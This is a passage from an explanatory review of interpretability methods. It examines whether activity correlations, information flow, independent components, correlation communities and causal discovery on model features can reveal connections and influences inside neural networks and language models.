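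Even a perfect match would not show which heads are connected, because information in this circuit passes from heads with one role to heads with another. Heads that share a role tend to do similar things with similar input, so grouping heads by correlated activity can suggest which of them work alike. Li and colleagues present their groups as candidates for testing by intervention, so their work does not reach the top of Lindsay's scale.

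### Removing one shared signal

Li and colleagues' second version, "partial" functional connectivity, conditions on only one variable, whereas the GLMs in the earlier sections condition on every other recorded neuron. To see how much this matters, take the first section's example, in which a shared cause C gives two unconnected units, A and B, a correlation of 0.5. Let a global signal G be the sum of C and 99 other independent sources, all with variance 1. Removing G from A and B lowers their covariance from 1 to 0.99 and their variances from 2 to 1.99, so their correlation only falls to 0.497, whereas removing C itself would reduce it to 0.

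The correction works well when a single signal accounts for most of what the heads share. It does little about a cause that affects only a few heads, such as an earlier head that responds to French. In Li and colleagues' results, it also slightly lowered the match with the known circuit, from 0.41 to 0.37.

If G includes A and B themselves, removing it can also create negative correlations, as conditioning on a common effect did in the first section. Li and colleagues followed a standard practice in brain imaging and set negative correlations to zero before grouping the heads, which also removes any evidence of real inhibition between them.

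For a head in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, full conditioning would include the 992 heads in earlier layers, as well as the embedding and the neurons between the attention layers, which Li and colleagues left out. It would also need the heads' output vectors, not just their lengths. The weak agreement between weights and correlations therefore does not test the GLM approach.

### Information flow and pruning

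In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) compared activity with the effect of removing connections, rather than with weights. They trained small networks on data with a built-in bias. One task was to predict from US census records whether a person had a high income, and in the data used, two thirds of the men and one third of the women had one. They then measured how much information each unit carried about the correct answer and, separately, about the person's sex.

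Their measure uses conditioning. With M for the answer or the sex, X for the activation of a unit and X′ for the activations of some other units in its layer, the information flow through the unit is

F = the largest value of I(M; X | X′) over every choice of X′

where I is the information that X gives about M once X′ is known. Searching over X′ catches information that two units carry only jointly. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin flips, and let M be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither unit alone reveals anything about M, but each reveals it completely once the other is known, so both have a flow of 1 bit.

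This search is practical only for narrow layers. A unit in a layer of three has two neighbours, which gives four possible choices of X′, including the empty set. In a layer of 3,072 units, each unit has 2^3071 possible choices.

Venkatesh and colleagues scored each connection by multiplying the flow through its source unit by the connection's absolute weight, so the measure requires knowing the weights. If a unit has outgoing weights of 2 and 0.5, the first connection always scores four times as high as the second, regardless of the recorded activity. Activity affects only how a unit's connections compare with those of other units.

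They then cut each connection in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and bias changed. Negative correlations in the table mean that cutting connections with more flow caused larger drops. Each row pools the results of 100 networks trained from different starting weights. Each cell lists figures from the first layer of connections to the last. For the handwritten digits, Venkatesh and colleagues left out the connections from the input to save computation, so the figures start with the connections leaving the first hidden layer.

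| Network and data | Flow about the answer, and accuracy | Flow about the protected attribute, and bias |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, synthetic data | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| One hidden layer, census data | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Two hidden layers, census data | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Five hidden layers, handwritten digits | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, 0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, 0.03, 0.12 |

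In the small networks, flow predicted the effect of a cut moderately well in the early layers and poorly in the last. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to the design of the output, in which two units carry the same information, so damaging one has little effect. In the deepest network, which sorted images of digits, the correlations were close to zero throughout. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single connection has little effect on the output of a network that size, though it was tiny by current standards, with six units in each hidden layer.

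The method was more useful for choosing which units or connections to weaken. On the synthetic data, gradually weakening those with the most flow about the protected attribute relative to flow about the answer cut bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2.

These correlations concern a connection's effect on the final output, so they do not show whether one unit directly influences the next. They also do not separate the contribution of the activity from that of the weight, and a large weight alone might predict much of the effect of cutting the connection.

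Venkatesh and colleagues give two examples in which information flow does not match the effect of removal. In the first, a unit carries much information about M, but all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it changes nothing. In the second, a ReLU unit adds two inputs, M, which is 0 or 1, and W, which is independent of M and so carries no information about it. When W is 0, the output equals M. When W is below −1, the output is always 0. Removing W therefore changes how the output depends on M, because W controls whether M reaches the output. Recordings of M and W alone would not reveal the zero weights in the first example or the role of W in the second.

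### Correlation maps within a layer

*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* describes a way to predict a language model's performance from correlations between its activations, without comparing those correlations with the weights. For each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, the researchers correlated every pair of numbers in one layer's hidden state. They then trained a simple model to predict, from this correlation matrix, how well the language model had predicted the text. Using about 10,000 texts for each of three small language models, they found that the matrices explained 85% to 91% of the variance in performance on new texts, compared with 39% to 43% for the activations themselves. The strongest 1% of the correlations alone explained more than 60%.

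This shows that the correlations contain information about how the model is handling a text, but not that the correlated units influence one another. All the units in each matrix belong to the same layer and are correlated at the same token, so none of the links can be a direct influence. The correlations also depend on the text, because computer code and a news report would activate different combinations of units. The two kinds of text also differ in how easy they are to predict. The comparison with activations is uneven, because a layer with 768 activations has 294,528 distinct pairs to correlate.

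The researchers also set 1% of the units in a middle layer to zero in five Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Choosing the most strongly correlated units, or "hubs", reduced accuracy on a test of general knowledge by 45% to 70%, whereas choosing units at random reduced it by less than 1%. Choosing the units with the highest activations also reduced accuracy greatly, but less than choosing the hubs did. The models therefore depend on the hubs, but setting a unit to zero removes all its effects on later layers, so the experiment does not measure its links to particular units in its own layer.

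Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from brain imaging called independent component analysis. It treats the recorded activity as a weighted sum of a few hidden sources that are as independent of each other as possible:

X = A · S

Here X is the recorded activity, S the activity of the sources, and A the strength with which each source drives each unit. Liu and colleagues define a functional network as the units that one source drives strongly. The formula has no term for one unit acting on another, so common input must account for every correlation. As in the retina, a good fit cannot show whether the correlations come from common input or from coupling between the units.

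Liu and colleagues extracted ten networks from a pooled set of texts and looked for them in individual texts, counting a match when the overlap was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across news, encyclopedia entries, mathematics and code, they found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in the larger Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suspect that larger models divide their work among more networks, which ten components and short texts cannot capture. Alternatively, the method may find less stable structure in those models. Disabling key networks, which typically contained less than 2% of the units, significantly impaired performance. As with the hub units, this shows that performance depends on those units but does not show how they are connected.

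### Correlated groups and exact derivatives

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) compared correlations with a true measure of influence. Their units were the individual numbers in the residual stream, 4,096 of them in two of the three models. For each layer, they calculated the exact derivative of every unit's value after the layer with respect to every unit's value before it, averaged over 1,000 texts. They also linked each unit to the 20 others it correlated with most strongly, and divided the units into communities, which are groups with many links inside them.

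The groups captured more of the variation in the derivatives than random groups of the same sizes. This agreement comes at least partly from the architecture, so it may not be evidence that correlated activity reflects how the network computes. Fernando and Guitchounts repeated the analysis on an untrained OLMo 3 7B, whose weights were random. The groups again captured more of the variation than random ones in all 32 layers, and by a larger margin than in any of the trained models. They recommend that studies of this kind always include an untrained network for comparison.

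Fernando and Guitchounts also asked whether changing a "boundary" unit, one with links to many different groups, has a larger effect on the next layer. In OLMo, this was true in no layer before training, in 14 of 32 layers about a third of the way through training, and in 24 by the end, although the differences were modest. In Gemma 4 E4B, boundary units had larger effects in 4 of 42 layers and smaller effects in 13. A unit's position in the correlation map is thus related to its total effect on the next layer, but even the direction of the relationship depends on the model and the layer.

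The comparison does not show whether a particular pair of correlated units has a large derivative between them. The derivatives also leave out part of the network's computation. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded activations at the last token of each text, but calculated the derivatives as if there were no earlier tokens to attend to.

### Causal discovery on model features

*Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses the most elaborate of these methods, combining conditioning with interventions. The researchers studied twelve features that correspond to symptoms of depression or mania, such as guilt and grandiosity. They found these features by training a sparse autoencoder on sentences labelled by symptom. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

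Lee and colleagues created a time series by having each model answer the same 30 questions 50 times. With each question, the model received only its previous answers to the other 29, so any influence between answers took exactly one step. During the first 25 steps, they strengthened one feature by adding its direction to the model's activations. They then stopped and checked whether the effects persisted.

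The study used J-PCMCI+ to infer which features influenced which. This method is for time series recorded under several conditions, here different interventions, and tests whether two features are still related once others are held fixed. The task avoids some of the difficulties of spike trains because the order of cause and effect is known and the delay is always one step.

In Qwen3-32B, the inferred links grouped the features into two clusters, depression and mania. Features within each cluster mostly reinforced one another from one step to the next, while links between the clusters were sparser and often negative. Strengthening one feature also raised related ones, and many stayed high after the intervention stopped. Larger models had denser links.

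However, these links run from one set of answers to the next. If guilt at one step raises low self-esteem at the next, the influence passes through the text that the model wrote and then read, and through every layer of the network. No single weight or virtual weight corresponds to such a link, so it cannot be checked against the weights. It is direct only relative to the twelve chosen features. A feature outside the set, such as one for negative language in general, could drive several of them and produce false links.

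The interventions show that strengthening one feature affects others over time. But the causal discovery used data from these same interventions, so their support for the inferred links is not fully independent. A stricter test would be to infer the links from undisturbed runs, predict the effect of each intervention, and only then carry it out.

### Scoring a full regression

None of these studies regressed each unit on all the units that feed it and compared the coefficients with the weights. Such a test would show how far rounding, near-copies and limited text interfere with the exact recovery described earlier when the network is a trained model. GPT-2 Small would be convenient for this test because its virtual weights are easy to calculate and the full regression for a last-layer neuron needs only about 44,000 tokens of varied text.

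The researchers could then leave out the attention heads, the embedding or some of the neurons, and count how many false links appear each time. Running plain correlation on the same recording would show how much conditioning helps. Because a correctly inferred weight may have no effect on real text, they would also need to compare the coefficients with ablation results.
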